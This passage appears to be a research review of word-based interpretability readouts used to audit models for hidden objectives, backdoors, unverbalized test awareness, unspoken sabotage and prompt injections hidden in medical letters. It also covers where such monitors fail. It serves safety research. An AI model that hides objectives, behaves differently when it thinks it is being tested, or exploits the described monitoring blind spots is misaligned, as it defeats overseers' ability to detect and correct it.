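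Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also had an AI agent audit a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the hidden objective of exploiting reward models. Agents with an autoencoder could find the root cause without seeing any training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. However, the autoencoder had an advantage because it began as a copy of the audited model, which had already been trained on documents about the supposed flaws. An autoencoder trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint produced descriptions that mentioned reward models. Descriptions from one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but not reward models, so an auditor using only that autoencoder would have missed the objective behind the biases.

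### How a risky state could escape

Misaligned thinking may not always pass through words. *Verbalizable Representations* points out that models carry out well-practised computations outside J-space, and that a misaligned behaviour might also happen there if training had reinforced it often enough. For example, a coding model that has learned to weaken the encryption in every program of a certain type might do so without representing the word "sabotage", just as it can put an adjective in the right place without representing the word "adjective". No one has demonstrated such a case, but a J-lens audit would be a poor way to look for one.

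A training experiment in the same paper gives mixed evidence. The researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect on ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked. Afterwards it was more honest even when nobody interrupted. On a test where the model reports on a bug that an agent has fabricated, its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the J-lens directions for 176 words about ethics and reflection raised the score back to 0.22, so most of this improvement depended on named directions. On a test with deceptive role-plays, the score fell from 0.38 to 0.05. Removing the directions for 63 such words raised it only to 0.23, compared with 0.48 for the untrained model after the same removal. Much of the second improvement therefore depended on something else, which could be words missing from the list or something that has no word.

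Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise a related worry about backdoors, in which a secret trigger switches on a behaviour. A model may be unable to describe its own trigger even though other methods can detect it. They are unsure whether an autoencoder would find such information. This has not been an obvious problem in their audits so far, but an audit based on descriptions might not reveal what the descriptions leave out.

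### When a name isn't enough

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) found in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* that no current method reliably detects when a model is thinking "this is a test", though that thought is about as easy to put into words as any. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on documents about a fictional family of models that put the symbol § in their answers whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. Further training stopped most of the model's written reasoning about tests but kept the symbol, so the researchers could use it to label each prompt. When they told the model it was not being evaluated, the symbol appeared in less than 1% of answers on every dataset where they tried this.

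They then tried to predict the symbol from hidden states, using ten probes, 22 readouts based on the J-lens, and activation oracles, which answer questions about a state. They built all of these on the original model, so none of them had learned what the symbol meant. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC) just before the model starts to reason, where guessing would score 0.5.

| Prompts | Best probe | Best J-lens readout | Best oracle readout |
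|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user conversations) | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Triggers | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The BBH scores mean little, because the first word of each prompt is almost enough to identify its label. On Triggers, a set of prompts for studying test awareness, all three methods scored close to chance. Even these scores are somewhat inflated, because Donnelly and colleagues picked the best version of each method after seeing the results.

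The symbol is an imperfect label. It appeared on nearly all multiple-choice exam questions but on only 5% of the harmful requests in one safety benchmark, so the model seems to respond mainly to things that look like exam questions. The model may also recognise some tests only later, while it reasons. But the lack of a word can't explain the low scores.

The medical study *What the model knows but does not say* (Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the result can depend on the risk. The researchers hid instructions in 50 hospital discharge letters and gave the letters to Gemma-3-27B. A publicly available autoencoder described the model's hidden states, and a second model, which did not see the letters, searched the descriptions for signs of hidden instructions.

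One instruction, disguised as a style guide, was to leave out diagnoses and sound reassuring. The judge detected it from the descriptions in 49 of 50 cases, and from the model's answers in only 2. Another instruction was to favour the blood pressure drug nifedipine. When the researchers delivered it by forging the markers that separate turns in a conversation, the model recommended nifedipine in all 50 answers. The judge detected this instruction from the descriptions in 7 cases and from the answers in none.

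A phrase such as "prefer nifedipine" would accurately name the second instruction. But nifedipine is a normal treatment for high blood pressure, so a description that mentioned it would look like ordinary medicine. The second half of premise 2 requires the reader to recognise the words as a warning.

### The selection effect

The successful audits concern things that people already worried about and had words for, such as tests, lies, graders and blackmail. This is partly unavoidable, because someone reading a list of words can report only the states that produced a recognisable word. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 kinds of risky state, 60 have names, and readouts find 54 of those. The published record would contain the same 54 successes whether or not the 40 unnamed kinds existed.

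Some tests build this selection into their design, because the secret they look for is a word and the researchers already know which one. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses twelve models trained to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The descriptions stated the word at 14 to 27% of positions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) described the difference between such models' hidden states and those of the original models, and recovered the secret word for most of the trained models. These tests are useful for checking whether an autoencoder still works after someone fine-tunes the model.

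Agreement between readouts doesn't solve the problem either, because two methods that both depend on words can agree completely and miss the same states. *Verbalizable Representations* reports that a J-lens score based on the words "fictional" and "simulation" picked out the states that an autoencoder had flagged as test-aware, with an AUC of 0.85. An AI auditor using the J-lens also did about as well as one using an autoencoder on four of six transcripts, but that comparison used the autoencoder's own findings as the answer key.

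A better test would identify harmful outcomes without using a readout, then count how many the readout had flagged, using criteria fixed in advance. Donnelly's and Hauke's teams come closest to this. Their results range from near chance to 98%, and are much more mixed than those of the audits. But both teams started from conditions that were easy to name.

### Distances, voices and altered pictures

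Suppose a robot's hidden states represent a person as 1.5 metres away when the person is half a metre away. A perfect description of those states would be "person, 1.5 metres away", which sounds safe. The danger is that the states don't match the world, and nobody could detect that from a description of the states alone.

Researchers have to compare the model's estimate with a measurement. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) allows this comparison for a model's answers. It shows models a map with markers for a robot and a person, and asks how many metres apart they are at each moment and whether they touch. A model could answer correctly without using that distance to control a robot's movements.

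*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) used pairs of simulated scenes, with and without a hazard, to test whether a driving model's visual representation contained the hazard. It concludes that having this information does not ensure that the model avoids the obstacle. With a hazard 8 metres ahead, the model usually braked almost to a stop, but too late to avoid entering the space the obstacle occupied. In real scenes, the distance it planned to travel followed the car's own speed far more closely than the distance to the obstacle. The words "obstacle" and "brake" would both have been accurate here, but the risk lay in how little the obstacle's distance influenced the plan. That influence is a relation between states, so it can't be read from a single state.

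*Beyond Behaviour* (2026) found a similar pattern in robot models that watched videos of developing accidents. Their internal states became more unusual as the harm approached, more clearly in the parts that process vision and language than in the parts that generate movement. Controlling for moving objects and changes in appearance removed about two-thirds of the difference, so much of the response may not have been to danger. Still, a readout from the language part could contain "danger" while the movement hardly changed.

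A manipulative tone of voice is hard to name for another reason. The same warm, urgent voice can come from a worried friend or a fraudster, so the words "warm" and "urgent" would be correct but wouldn't distinguish between them. Whether the voice is manipulative depends on what the speaker wants and whether the claims are true. There seems to be no published test of a word readout on such a voice. Researchers could design one around recordings like those used by Koduru and colleagues, in which the same sentences are spoken in different styles. Actors could make the same request neutrally and in a way meant to pressure the listener, and researchers could check whether the readouts differ.

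The closest evidence concerns callers' emotions and comes from a model's written notes, not its hidden states. In *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026), Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote a sentence about how each caller sounded before choosing an action. In 30 emotional calls where it acted on the words alone, it understated, denied or mislabelled the caller's state in its note. It described one abusive tirade as "frustrated... but civil", so anyone screening the notes for "abusive" would have missed that call. In 22 of the 30 calls, the model identified the emotion when it had to choose from a list. A model's free description of an emotion can therefore be much milder than the label it can pick from a list.

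For altered pictures, the result depends on the alteration. Hauke's team also hid their instructions below 19 medical images as faint grey text, an alteration that is itself made of words. The judge detected the instructions from the descriptions in 15 to 18 cases, depending on the instruction and how the team delivered it, compared with 4 to 10 from the answers.

*MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tests a purely visual change, the removal of an essential part of an object from a photograph. After reasoning in writing, Qwen3-VL-8B reported the part as not visible in only 29.4% of the edited pictures. A probe on the model's final hidden state separated edited from original pictures with an AUC of 0.89, while the logit lens, which uses word scores, reached 0.75 at the output. The probe may have partly detected traces of the editing, but even so, more information was available than the word scores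 showed. A missing part is also hard to show in a list of nearest words, because a bicycle without a chain still looks mostly like "bicycle" and "wheel".

### What a clean readout is worth

A hypothetical example shows how much the third premise matters. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 models are risky, and a readout wrongly flags 5% of the safe models. It catches 90% of the risky models whose risky state has a name, and none of the other risky models.

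Of the 900 safe models, 855 get a clean readout. If all the risky states have names, 10 risky models also get one, and

risk after a clean readout = 10 / (10 + 855) ≈ 1.2%.

If only 60% have names, the readout misses 6 of the 60 nameable cases and all 40 of the others:

risk after a clean readout = 46 / (46 + 855) ≈ 5.1%.

A clean readout cuts the risk from 10% to about an eighth of that in the first case, but only halves it in the second. Improving the readout hardly helps there, because even one that caught every nameable state would leave a risk of 40 / 895, or about 4.5%. Nobody knows the true share of nameable states, and because of the selection effect, it can't be estimated from published successes.

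The same calculation works with the results of Hauke's team. Suppose one letter in ten contains a hidden instruction. In each of the two tasks, the judge raised a false alarm on 1 of the 50 clean letters. A clean result would lower the risk from 10% to about 0.2% for the style guide, but only to 8.9% for the forged instruction about nifedipine. A single number for how well a readout works can therefore be very misleading if nobody knows which attack to expect.

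### Words as a first screen

There are still good reasons to use word readouts despite these problems. An alarming word can be informative even when a list without one is not. In the invented example where 60% of states are nameable, the readout would flag 54 risky models and 45 safe ones, so a flagged model would have a 55% chance of being risky, up from 10%.

The J-lens also takes little compute. *Silent Alarm* (2026) uses it to look for signs that a model recognises danger, in a single pass before the model answers. Testing the model's behaviour can take several hundred further steps to generate the answer, plus a second model to grade it. An autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each hidden state, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. It would make sense to run the J-lens everywhere and the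 autoencoder only where something looks odd.

Some states remain that neither method can put into words. Hauke and colleagues suggest adding a simple numerical classifier to catch the forged instructions. They cite an earlier probe that detected injected instructions with average error rates of about 1%. But a probe may miss an attack that its labelled examples don't cover.

A second method helps most if it misses different cases from the first. Suppose a probe catches 70% of the risky models, whether or not their states have names, and raises false alarms on 5% of the safe ones. If its errors are independent of the readout's, the risk after two clean results falls from 5.1% to 1.7%. If the probe also misses all 40 unnameable cases, the risk stays near 5%. Donnelly and colleagues found examples of both. On EvalAwareBench, the J-lens and the oracle detected some signal where the best probe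 detected almost none, but on Triggers all three failed.

Behavioural tests don't require anyone to name a hidden state. A sensor can measure how close a robot's hand comes to a person and how hard it presses. But the blackmail experiment shows that a model may behave well partly because it treats the scenario as a possible test. A word readout can help researchers notice when a scenario isn't convincing. For the driving model, the most direct test is to move the obstacle in a simulator while keeping the car's speed the same, and check whether the planned path changes.
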